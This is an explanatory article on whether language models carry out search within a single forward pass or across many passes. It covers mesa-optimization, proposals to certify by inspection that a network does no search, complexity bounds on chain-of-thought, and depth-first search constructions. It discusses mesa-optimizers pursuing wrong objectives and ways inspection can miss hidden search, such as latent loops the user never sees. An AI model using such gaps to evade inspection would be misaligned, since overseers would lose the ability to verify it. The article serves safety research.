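# Search carried out over many forward passes of a language model

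## Forward passes, outer loops and the idea of certifying that a network does no search

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A forward pass is one run of the network, from its input to those probabilities. A chatbot needs hundreds or thousands of forward passes to write an answer, each on a text one token longer than the last. In computer science, a program searches when it generates candidate answers, actions or plans, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to choose one or to decide what to try next. For example, a chess program searches when it tries out moves and scores the resulting positions. Its look-ahead is how many steps ahead it considers before choosing.

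A language model could do within-pass search, where all the work happens in the activations (the intermediate numbers) of one forward pass, or across-pass search, where different passes produce the candidates, evaluate them and choose among them. Several arguments about dangerous AI depend on whether a system searches at all, and researchers who look inside language models often study how a model arrives at a single next token. Even if they examine a network carefully and find no search, the network still runs in a loop whenever anyone uses it, and it is unclear what the finding implies about that loop.

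### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, describe the layers as reading from and writing to a shared channel, the residual stream. Every token of the input starts out as a list of numbers, a vector. Leaving aside some rescaling, layer ℓ changes the vectors in two steps:

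h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) stands for all the vectors after layer ℓ. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions in the text, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token. In autoregressive decoding, the surrounding software picks a token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

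Each forward pass receives the visible token chosen by the previous pass, along with a cache. In every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each position. The key governs how much later positions draw on that position, and the value is the information they get from it. A position in these models can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so adding a token at the end changes nothing the network has already computed, and the software stores the old keys and values instead of recomputing them. Deleting the cache would do little except slow the process down, since the network could rebuild it from the text.

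Still, the cache lets a later pass use intermediate results that don't appear in the text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets, and at the line break before the second line they swapped in activations from a run with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the swap at layer 33 changed the second line to the other rhyme in 63 per cent of samples (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). The rhyming word comes about eight tokens after the line break, so activations at the line break affected a word produced several passes later.

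The cache cannot carry a result from a higher layer to a lower one. Layer 20 at the newest position can use what layer 19 left at earlier positions, but not what layer 21 left there. A result from the top of the network can get back to the bottom only as a chosen token. The number of layers is also the same for every token, however hard the question. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI company Conjecture, points out that this puts a hard cap on the number of sequential steps in a pass. It adds that layers do not share weights, so training has to build a separate copy of any subroutine that the search uses repeatedly, such as one that evaluates a chess position. How much the cap rules out is a question for complexity theory, but each further pass adds another run through all the layers.

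### Search as the mark of an agent

Much of the safety debate about search starts from a definition proposed in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of outputs, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, whatever its behaviour looks like. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no algorithm.

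"Risks from Learned Optimization" warns that training might unintentionally produce a network that runs its own search, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. Training is itself a search, over network weights, for a network that scores well, and the objective of the inner search need not match the one the trainers used. The paper imagines an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may navigate expertly to the red objects. A network that followed rules of thumb would mostly fail in a maze unlike any in training, whereas one that searches with the wrong objective stays competent and can work out new and extreme ways of getting the wrong thing. This is why some safety arguments treat internal search as the mark of an agent.

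They also gave a reason to expect it, in the form of a toy model. Suppose the world presents N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and training has P bits of optimization power to spend. Finding a network that itself does x bits of searching on the spot costs f(x) of that budget, and the remainder goes on tuning behaviour for the N situations separately. Each situation then gets, in total,

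(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits. As N grows the first term dwindles and x does not, so varied environments favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues grant that the model rests on questionable simplifications, and they name a force on the other side: pressure to finish quickly favours ready-made heuristics. A forward pass of fixed depth applies that pressure at every token.

Search may be the wrong thing to test for. The same paper says in a footnote that the real danger is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses a different criterion, under which dangerous agency requires affordances (ways of acting on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence together. A network that does no search might still count as an agent by that standard.

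### What a certificate would claim

If search is the criterion, one possible safety measure is to look inside the network and establish that it does not search. A certificate of no search would be a claim, based on inspecting a network's weights or activations, that no single forward pass carries out search. This is still a proposal, and nobody appears to have issued such a certificate for a language model.

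The clearest forerunner of certifying that a network does no search is "microscope AI", a proposal in Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a purely predictive model, use transparency tools to verify that it performs no optimization, and then study what it has learned instead of letting it act. Hubinger cautioned that it may be impossible to separate modelling from optimizing, because a model that can answer "what is the best action for this agent in this state?" plausibly has to optimize to do so. He also noted that the tools have to work in practice and catch optimization before the model becomes deceptive.

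*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later defined a "certificate" strictly, as a rule for running experiments and deciding when to stop, under which the probability of asserting a false claim is at most α, whatever the network's mechanism. Whether such a rule can establish a true claim depends on D*, the information per trial, under the best allocation of experiments, that separates the actual mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. If it is positive, a rule that is certain to reach its verdict needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average, which is about 300 when α is 5 per cent and D* is 0.01.

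Behaviour alone can leave D* at zero. He and colleagues built two small networks, one with feedback and one without, whose outputs at the moment of reading were identical for every input. No behavioural test at that moment could tell them apart, but recordings of a single internal unit did so with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. The method also works on language models. In seven of them, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, the team certified a mechanism for refusing requests and 220 of 223 claims about circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task. One such claim was that a model's circuit for recalling facts consists of exactly two attention heads. "This network does not search" is much harder to certify. To compute D* for it, one would have to describe every way a network could search, since any of them would falsify the claim, and nobody has that list. *Searching for Search*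 gives an idea of how long it might be. A person at a chessboard may look for threats to parry instead of listing moves, and a network that did the same would hold candidates that are not moves.

Researchers could inspect the network in several ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some piece of information from the activations. They can patch activations, as in the couplet experiment, to test whether the network uses that information. Or they can trace a whole circuit to see what each component passes to the others. These methods do not always agree. Using probes, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there.

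Finding search, or something close to it, in a network is easier than certifying that there is none. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined Leela Chess Zero's network, which picks a move in one forward pass. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy in positions with a single best line, and interventions showed that the network depends on such information. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) traced the same network's look-ahead up to seven moves and found evidence that it considers several lines of play. Inspection can therefore detect search-like computation in a transformer, so failing to find it in another network would be some evidence that it is absent.

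Failing to find search in a network would be only limited evidence that it does none. *Searching for Search* points out that an experiment that looks for candidates in a form a linear probe can read provides little evidence about candidates in other forms. Some methods examine a simpler proxy that approximates the network's activations instead of the network itself, and Barez and colleagues warn that a mechanism missing from the proxy may still exist in the original.

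The published result closest to such a certificate relies on how a network is trained instead of on inspecting it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a "Scientist AI", whose core is a network that estimates how probable statements are and is never rewarded in training for the consequences of its answers. They prove that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to yield a dangerous predictor, and they argue that the predictor is not itself an agent. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, says in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the result is a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee", and that it doesn't cover larger agentic systems built on top of the predictor. A certificate about single passes would need a similar exclusion, because benign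 parts can combine into something that isn't benign, a point the Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes about neurons.

### Optimizers inside a pass and across passes

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, another essay from Conjecture, separates the two places where search could occur. Millidge first distinguishes direct optimizers from amortized ones. A direct optimizer works out an answer to each problem as it comes, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves. An amortized optimizer applies a mapping from problems to answers that it has learned from many examples. One forward pass of a language model looks amortized, but a direct optimizer might form inside the mapping if solving the problem directly is the best way to get the answer right. Millidge thinks, with stated uncertainty, that a powerful direct optimizer would be quite hard to fit into the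 pass, because the pass has a fixed length, no recurrence and no support for branching.

An optimizer could also form across linked passes, because earlier passes write tokens that later passes take as input. Millidge expects this to be difficult in ordinary text prediction, since the tokens would have to carry hidden information while still reading as normal prose. With a scratchpad or an external memory, the information doesn't need to be hidden, because passing it forward is "almost entirely the point". Millidge adds in a footnote that prompting a model to write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before its answer, elicits a very basic form of direct optimization. Models now routinely write such text, called a reasoning trace, so the case Millidge covered in a few lines of a postscript is now the usual one.

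A language model can carry out a search over many forward passes without any single pass having to generate, score and compare all the candidates. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to list ten restaurants for a birthday dinner, rate each out of ten for a party with two vegetarians and a small child, and pick the best. The first hundred or so passes write the names, and each only has to continue the list plausibly. Later passes use the request and a name to write a rating beside that name. The last few find the highest rating and copy out the name next to it. The candidates and scores are in the text, along with the objective, which the user typed in.

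Suppose a language model writes down a score for each of several restaurants, then picks the Italian one, which it gave a 9. This is search only if the choice depends on the scores. The model may have favoured the Italian restaurant from the start and produced scores to match. One can test this by changing the 9 to a 4 in the text and letting the model continue from there. If the pick changes, the choice depended on the scores, and a certificate that the network does no search within a single forward pass could still be true.

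### What directs the loop

In the restaurant case the user dictated the procedure, but an outer program, or scaffold, can also supply it. A scaffold is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly, stores the outputs and determines the next prompt. It could request the ten restaurants in ten separate calls, send each name to a fresh call for its rating, and sort the ratings itself, so that no call receives the whole list. The Scientist AI design deliberately puts planning in a scaffold. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes an action, such as deploying a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and a further layer compares the forecasts with safety thresholds before allowing the action. Even if the predictor is as disinterested as its designers hope, the system as a whole still generates a candidate action and evaluates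 it.

Training can instead put the search procedure into the model's weights, with the state of the search kept in the text the model writes. Such a model lists options, judges them and backtracks without being prompted to, while the software around it only appends tokens. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes one example, Searchformer, a transformer that Lehnert and colleagues trained to imitate A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths.

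The model can also loop without writing anything, by feeding a hidden vector from the end of one step into the start of the next. Researchers call this latent reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues made the general point in 2019 that a network has more time to complete its computations if it can save and recall intermediate results. Their simple example was the recurrent network, which passes activations from one time step to the next. In such a loop, vectors as well as tokens can travel from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The vectors could hold ten restaurants and their ratings, for example, while the user reads only the name of the winner.

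## What complexity theory says one pass can compute and what a chain of passes can

Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time, memory or circuitry needed to solve them. Researchers have used it to work out how the fixed number of layers in a forward pass limits what one pass can compute, and to measure how much more a network can compute when it reads its own output and runs again.

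### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates. Bits enter at one end, each gate computes the AND, OR or NOT of its inputs, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer, which is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Complexity theory studies how their size and depth grow with n.

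TC0 is the class of problems that a family of circuits can solve with constant depth and a size at most polynomial in the input length. The gates may take any number of inputs and may include majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Adding up a list of numbers and sorting it are both in TC0. Without majority gates, the class becomes AC0, which is provably smaller.

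The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains why a transformer with a fixed number of layers falls inside TC0. Each operation in a layer can be computed by a small circuit. Attention computes a weighted average over all n positions, which requires majority gates. Each layer then becomes a circuit of constant depth. Stacking L layers multiplies the depth by L, and the total is still constant because L does not depend on n. The argument assumes that the network uses about log n bits of precision, roughly what it needs to count positions. If the number of bits is also constant, the transformer falls inside AC0.

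This bound limits depth but still allows a lot of parallel computation. A constant-depth circuit of polynomial size can evaluate polynomially many candidates in parallel and pick the best, as long as each evaluation is shallow. Membership in TC0 therefore does not rule out search within a single pass. Computations in which each step needs the result of the previous one, for as many steps as the input requires, seem to lie outside TC0.

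The standard example is directed graph connectivity: given a list of one-way edges, decide whether some route leads from one node to another. This problem is complete for a class called NL, which means that a TC0 solution to it would put everything in NL inside TC0. Two other problems have the same status for other classes. Tracking the state of a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states that reads a string symbol by symbol) is complete for NC1, and working out what a given Boolean circuit outputs is complete for P, the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The classes nest as follows, with L standing for the problems solvable in logarithmic memory:

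TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

Most complexity theorists expect TC0 to be smaller than P, but nobody has proved it. Every claim that one pass cannot decide connectivity on arbitrarily large graphs is therefore also unproven.

### What the loop adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, gave the loop a precise definition. Let f be the function that takes a text and returns the next token, and let a dot stand for appending. Then

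f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x))

Running the transformer with t(n) decoding steps on an input x of length n means applying this rule t(n) times. CoT(t(n)) is the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer solves in this way. Their main result is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

where TIME(t(n)) contains the problems that a Turing machine solves in about t(n) steps. A Turing machine is the textbook model of a computer: a head moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time, following a finite table of rules.

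In the proof, each new token records one step of the machine: its state, the symbol it wrote and the direction the head moved. Producing the next token requires the symbol now under the head, but no single token stores the tape. The pass therefore adds up the recorded moves to find the head's position, then finds the most recent step at which the head was in that position and reads the symbol written there.

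Attention complicates the second lookup because it produces averages where the construction needs sums. The pass has the position divided by i at step i and the position divided by j at step j, so the two fractions differ even when the positions are the same. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by storing a number x as the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) scaled to length one. Dividing both x and 1 by i doesn't change the scaled vector, and two such vectors have an inner product of 1 only if the numbers they store are equal. The construction also idealizes the attention and slightly changes the masking and normalization.

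Each of these passes looks up a few facts and applies a fixed table, without planning anything, even when the Turing machine is running an elaborate search.

How much a chain of passes adds to a single pass depends on its length. If the number of steps is proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input, the chain adds almost nothing. Merrill and Sabharwal at first showed only that such chains stay within L. Li, Liu and colleagues later tightened the bound to TC0, the same class as a single pass, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), and Merrill and Sabharwal state it as a theorem in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). The bound holds because there are few possible chains. With two possible tokens and an input of length 1,000, a chain of ten tokens can take only 1,024 forms. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them in parallel,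 testing whether each token is the one the network would have written, and keep the chain that passes.

With a number of steps proportional to the input length n, a transformer can recognize every regular language. It does this by simulating a finite automaton, writing down the state after each symbol so that each pass computes only one transition. Chains of this length cannot recognize all context-free languages, the kind that describe nested brackets and most programming languages, unless those languages can be parsed in roughly quadratic time.

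Merrill and Sabharwal show that about n² steps are enough for directed connectivity. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, and with no limit on steps, they can simulate any Turing machine. A polynomial number of forward passes can still be very large, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running so many with a large model is probably impractical.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result using circuits. They showed that a transformer with constant depth and constant precision can use T intermediate steps to compute anything that a circuit of size T computes. The chain can write the value of one gate per token, placing every gate after its inputs, so that each pass evaluates a single gate. The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another in a single pass, while a chain allows up to T. The theorem allows a different transformer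 for each input length, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation uses one transformer for all lengths.

They also trained small transformers on four tasks. One layer was enough for parity, which is easy to compute in parallel. The other three tasks, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, seem to need serial work. Networks without a chain either needed many layers for these tasks or failed, while networks with a chain succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

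### A search in which every pass looks one edge ahead

A simulated Turing machine can run any search algorithm, but the resulting text would be a log of head movements. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Xutao Ma and Somayeh Sojoudi studied a more natural case, in which the text is the search itself. The prompt lists the edges of a directed graph and names a root to start from and a target. The model then writes one node after another, following depth-first search. At each step it moves to an unvisited neighbour or, if there is none, returns to the node from which it first reached the current one. It stops when it reaches the target, or when it is back at the root with nothing left to explore.

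One layer is poorly suited to this task, even when exactly one edge leaves the current node and the model only has to name the node at its other end. Ma and Sojoudi prove that a one-layer transformer then needs a representation size (heads × width × bits of precision) at least proportional to the number of edges. Representation size measures how many bits a layer of attention can deliver to one position. On dense graphs with N nodes, it must grow at least in proportion to N².

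The proof treats the network as a way for two people to communicate. Alice has a long string of bits and encodes each one in the endpoint of a different edge. Bob wants one of those bits and selects it by changing where one edge starts. If the transformer answers correctly, its attention heads have in effect carried a message from Alice to Bob. Alice does not know which bit Bob wants, so the message has to be about as long as her string.

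With two layers, a representation size of about N log N is enough. An edge occupies separate tokens for its start and its end, and the first layer copies each token's predecessor into it. After that, the token for an edge's end also holds its start, and each node in the trace also holds the node visited just before. The second layer has two attention heads:

- The forward head finds the edges that start at the current node and gives a score of about c₁ to the nodes they lead to. It also subtracts every node already in the trace, so visited nodes drop out.
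- The backtracking head collects the moves into and out of the current node. A trip to a neighbour and back cancels out, which leaves a score of about c₂ on the node from which the search first arrived.

Since c₁ is larger than c₂, an unvisited neighbour always wins if there is one, and otherwise the model steps back.

Take a graph with edges S→A, S→B, A→C, B→D and D→T, with S as the root and T as the target. A and B tie at the first step, and either is a valid move. Suppose the model writes A.

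| Pass | Current node | What the pass has to look up | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | Edges lead to A and B, and neither is in the trace | A |
| 2 | A | An edge leads to C, which is not in the trace | C |
| 3 | C | No edge leaves C, and the search reached C from A | A |
| 4 | A | The only edge leads to C, already in the trace, and the search first reached A from S | S |
| 5 | S | Edges lead to A and B, and only B is not in the trace | B |
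| 6 | B | An edge leads to D, which is not in the trace | D |
| 7 | D | An edge leads to T, which is not in the trace | T |

In each pass, the model examines at most one edge beyond the current node, but over the whole trace it enters a dead end, leaves it and finds a route three edges long. Passes 1 and 5 both start from S, and their results differ only because of the text written between them. Deleting the first four written tokens would return the model to a tie between A and B.

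Under the usual definition, it is hard to deny that each pass is already a small search, since it scores several nodes and the highest score wins. Anyone certifying that a model does no search would need to say how they treat such cases. But the score depends only on whether a node is adjacent and whether it is in the trace, not on the target. Pass 7 writes T because T is an unvisited neighbour of D, and any other unvisited neighbour would score just as high. The target enters through the rule that ends the loop, so someone who inspected the second layer for an objective would find a preference for unvisited nodes and nothing about T.

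### Trading depth for steps

A deeper network can see further before each move. Ma and Sojoudi define a version of depth-first search with look-ahead L: if some unvisited neighbour is within L − 1 edges of the target, go there, and otherwise follow the ordinary rule. They prove that for every k ≥ 3 a transformer with k layers can carry this out with

L = 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³

The second layer records, for both ends of every edge, which nodes lie within one step. Each of the next k − 3 layers doubles that radius. For example, once the network has a set of the nodes within four steps of each node, it can find those within eight steps of a node by looking up the set for every member of that node's set. The last layer checks whether the target is in range.

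In the worked example, B is two edges from T, so the rule needs a look-ahead of at least three to prefer B to A at the start. A three-layer model has a look-ahead of two and may still visit A and C. A four-layer model has a look-ahead of three and writes B, D, T straight away. The number of layers can therefore determine whether the same graph and prompt produce a search spread over seven passes or one mostly finished in the first.

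The construction uses unmasked attention, which lets each position draw on later ones. Language models that generate text normally lack this. A longer look-ahead also does not guarantee the shortest route, or a much shorter search in the worst case, because the rule tests only whether the target is in range. In a large graph with a distant target, the deeper network has no more guidance than the two-layer one until the target is in range.

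### Training the two-layer network

The existence of suitable weights does not guarantee that training will find them. For the two-layer network, Ma and Sojoudi prove that gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, does find them. The training graphs all have the same shape, a short chain leading to a hub with several dead-end neighbours. The example trace visits each dead end and returns to the hub each time. The training data include this trace under every possible relabelling of the nodes, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing names.

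The forward head's signal grows twice as fast as the backtracking head's with respect to the logarithm of training time, so the network learns to choose an unvisited neighbour first and backtrack as a fallback. The error then shrinks towards zero on every directed graph with the same number of nodes, including graphs with cycles and branches that never appeared in training.

In an experiment with 16 nodes, Ma and Sojoudi tested the learned network on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. It classified most kinds of state correctly early in training. It took about 500 times as long to learn the last kind, in which the current node also has an edge back to the node the search came from, so both heads add to the same score.

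The result is limited because Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer by hand and trained only the part of the second layer that decides where to attend, from a carefully chosen starting point. The training data also contained correct search traces, so the network learned to continue a search already written out. Still, gradient training on one family of small, repetitive examples can produce a search procedure that works on unfamiliar graphs, even though each pass remains as limited in range as those in the table.

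### How many tokens reachability takes

If each pass does only a little, a long problem should need a long chain. In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) tried to prove this for reachability, also called directed connectivity. They modeled a language model as a bounded attention prefix oracle. Wherever the text is split in two, the model can use everything after the split to produce the next token. From the text before the split, it can use only a fixed-length summary, computed without using the later text, and a fixed number of individual tokens selected by attention.

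Under this restriction, deciding reachability in a graph with m edges takes a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to m. The proof constructs two graphs with different answers that, if the chain is too short, give the model the same summary and the same attended tokens at every step, so it writes the same chain for both and gets one wrong. One search algorithm needs only a number of tokens proportional to n², where n is the number of nodes, which matches the lower bound when the graph is dense. An earlier bound applies to transformers in which each attention head can attend to only one token. For these, deciding reachability in graphs without cycles takes at least on the order of m log n tokens.

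These bounds appear to conflict with the depth-first search above because the two assume different limits on how much each pass can carry. A depth-first search crosses each edge of its route at most twice, once going out and once coming back, so on 100 nodes it writes at most 198 further tokens, even if the graph has 9,900 edges. Ma and Sojoudi's network grows wider with the number of nodes, and a single pass can take in all the neighbours of a node at once, while the oracle's channels stay the same width. A lower bound on tokens therefore depends on the assumed width of a pass, and nobody knows quite what that width is for trained models.

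Experiments fit this picture. Tomlinson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reachability problems with up to 101 nodes and at most three times as many edges. With reasoning switched off, its accuracy soon fell to chance. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in line with the size of the problem. They then left the internal reasoning off and asked the model to reason in its visible output within a word limit. Limits of 50 and 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the larger graphs, while 200 words were enough. These results show that the model needs the tokens as it is now trained, but they don't rule out a better-trained model that needs fewer.

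### One long chain against many short ones

A model can use a fixed number of forward passes for one long chain or for many short chains followed by a vote. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on a graph made of two separate pieces, where the model must identify which of two nodes is in the same piece as the starting node.

The first theorem covers the extreme case. A single chain of polynomial length can solve the problem by writing out a breadth-first search. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than a coin toss, unless L is contained in TC0. A constant number of passes stays within TC0, and the vote adds only one majority gate, so the combined computation is still in the same complexity class as a single pass.

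For chains of intermediate length, Mirtaheri and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simpler model that gets information about the graph only by querying the neighbours of one node at a time. If each piece is a plain path of length 100 and the three named nodes are endpoints, 99 queries are always enough to find the answer, but with 49 or fewer the chance of being right is exactly one half. Voting across such short runs cannot help, because none of them gets any evidence about which answer is correct.

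The exponential gap comes from a graph with d sections in a row. In each section, a short path of length l and a long path of length 2l lead to the next junction, and the searcher cannot tell them apart at the start. With slightly more than 2ld queries, one run almost certainly gets through. With slightly less than 1.5ld queries, a run does better than random guessing only if it picks the short path unusually often, and the probability of this shrinks exponentially with d. A majority vote then needs exponentially many runs to be right two-thirds of the time. So shortening the chain by slightly more than a quarter can require exponentially many extra chains.

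This second result holds for searchers that can query only the start and nodes they have already seen. The paper acknowledges that its case for modelling a transformer this way is heuristic, and a deep network that searches many edges ahead in one pass would break the assumption. Experiments give it some support. In small transformers trained on the task, and in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, Mirtaheri and colleagues found a range in which offsetting a small cut in chain length required a large increase in the number of chains.

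### Real sizes and real training

The class boundaries above apply as inputs grow without limit, but a real model has a fixed number of layers and a limited context. Merrill and Sabharwal asked in 2025 how large a problem a given depth can handle. Their construction for connectivity on a graph of n nodes needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, so 32 layers, as in some small open models, are enough for up to 128 nodes, and 80 layers are enough for about 2.1 billion. Both figures are compatible with the TC0 bound, which rules out only a single fixed depth that works for graphs of every size.

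The construction pads the input with n³ blank tokens, about two million for 128 nodes, and uses some unmasked attention, so it does not show that an ordinary 80-layer language model can solve connectivity in one pass. GPT-5.2 fails without reasoning on graphs of about a hundred nodes, which suggests that training does not produce anything like this construction. But for problems of ordinary size, theory alone cannot prove that the search must take place over many passes. Determining where it happens would require looking inside the network.

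Whether training finds a solution that the weights could express seems to depend on the problem and the data. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to track a running product of permutations, a hard case of following an automaton. The sequence length they could handle doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers, close to the theoretical rate. Training was less successful on graph connectivity. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide connectivity whenever connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ steps apart, which is nine steps for two layers. A standard two-layer transformer trained on random graphs was almost perfect on more graphs of the same kind, but it nearly always failed on two separate chains of ten nodes, where connected nodes are at most nine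 steps apart.

For the simplified network, Ye and colleagues trace this kind of failure to the training data. Graphs with distances beyond the network's reach push it towards the shortcut of guessing that two nodes are connected if both have many edges. When they kept such graphs out of the training data, the network learned the real algorithm. Researchers have found many more such failures in controlled experiments on trained networks.

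### Which of the assumptions are still open

Several of the limits also depend on unproved statements about complexity classes. Whether those statements were still unproved needed checking in December 2026, because AI systems had settled a number of old questions in the field that autumn.

| Claim | What it assumes | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One pass cannot track every automaton on long inputs | TC0 ≠ NC1 | Apparently open |
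| One pass cannot decide directed connectivity on large graphs | TC0 ≠ NL | Apparently open |
| A vote over many constant-length chains cannot replace one long chain | TC0 does not contain L | Apparently open |
| Chains of linear length cannot recognize all context-free languages | No parser runs in roughly quadratic time | Apparently open |
| Chains of polynomial length cannot solve NP-hard problems | P ≠ NP | Open |
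| One pass with constant precision cannot compute majority | Nothing unproved | Proved |

In August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question. This means that TC0 had not been proved different from the classes in the first three rows either. NC1, L and NL all lie between TC0 and P, so a proof that TC0 differs from any of them would also have shown that it differs from P.

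The autumn's results are related to these questions but do not answer them. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described two proofs that VP ≠ VNP, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. This is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply, and it does not separate TC0 from any larger class. Aaronson also mentioned that the two companies had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long hard search problems must take. None of the results above assumed it. P ≠ NP itself remained unproved, and Aaronson put its probability at 96 per cent. Even a proof of it would not change the first three rows of the table.

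One of the new theorems does bear on the fourth row. The best general method for parsing context-free languages takes time nʷ, where w is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reported OpenAI's proof that w is exactly 9/4. This method therefore cannot run faster than about n²·²⁵, which is slightly slower than the quadratic time that would overturn the claim. A parser based on a different idea could still run in quadratic time.

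The gap between one pass and a chain in the last row of the table doesn't depend on any conjecture. With constant precision, a single pass stays within AC0, which provably cannot compute majority. A chain of polynomial length can, by the theorem of Li and colleagues. The constructions don't depend on a conjecture either. If TC0 turned out to equal P, some single pass of fixed depth could in principle decide connectivity on graphs of any size, but Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network would still move from S to T one edge at a time, visiting a dead end on the way.

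## Why a finding about each step does not carry over to the loop

Inspectors who certify that no single forward pass performs search would need a further argument to conclude that the running model does not search. They would have to show that what is true of each pass is also true of all the passes together. Such an argument exists for some properties but not for search, and a very small Turing machine is enough to show this.

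### What survives repetition

Merrill and Sabharwal write f for the function that takes a text and returns the next token, and fᵏ(x) for the text after k passes on a prompt x. A certificate that a model does no search applies to f, a single pass, but users receive fᵏ(x), where k is often in the thousands.

Some claims about f do extend to fᵏ. Let s be a token, and call a text clean if it does not contain s. Suppose f never returns s when it is given a clean text. If the prompt is clean, the first pass adds a token other than s, so the second pass is also given a clean text, and so on for any number of passes. Computer scientists call a property like cleanness an inductive invariant, because if it holds before a step, it holds afterwards. The assumption has to cover every clean text, including odd ones no user would type, because from the second pass on the input includes the model's own output.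 With random sampling, s can appear even after a clean text, because a standard language model gives every token a probability above zero. A developer who wants s never to appear therefore has to block it in the software that picks tokens.

Other properties weaken or disappear as the passes add up.

| If every single pass … | then after k passes … |
|---|---|
| adds a token other than s to any clean text | the text is still clean |
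| goes wrong with probability at most ε | something has gone wrong with probability at most kε |
| performs at most d steps in sequence | the computation may contain up to kd steps in sequence |
| looks at most one edge ahead in a graph | the text may contain a route many edges long |
| does no search | the loop as a whole may still search |

The second row matters for guarantees that hold only with high probability. If each pass independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, an answer of 5,000 tokens has about a 39 per cent chance of containing at least one error. The depth-first search in the previous section is an example of the fourth row.

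Absence of search differs from cleanness because it is a property of how f computes, and an invariant has to be about what one pass leaves for the next. A certificate that f does no search doesn't limit what the text may contain, so the text can hold candidates and scores that no single pass produced together. An invariant about the text, such as "the text never contains a list of options with ratings", would carry over to the loop, but a model that satisfied it could not compare two phones for a customer.

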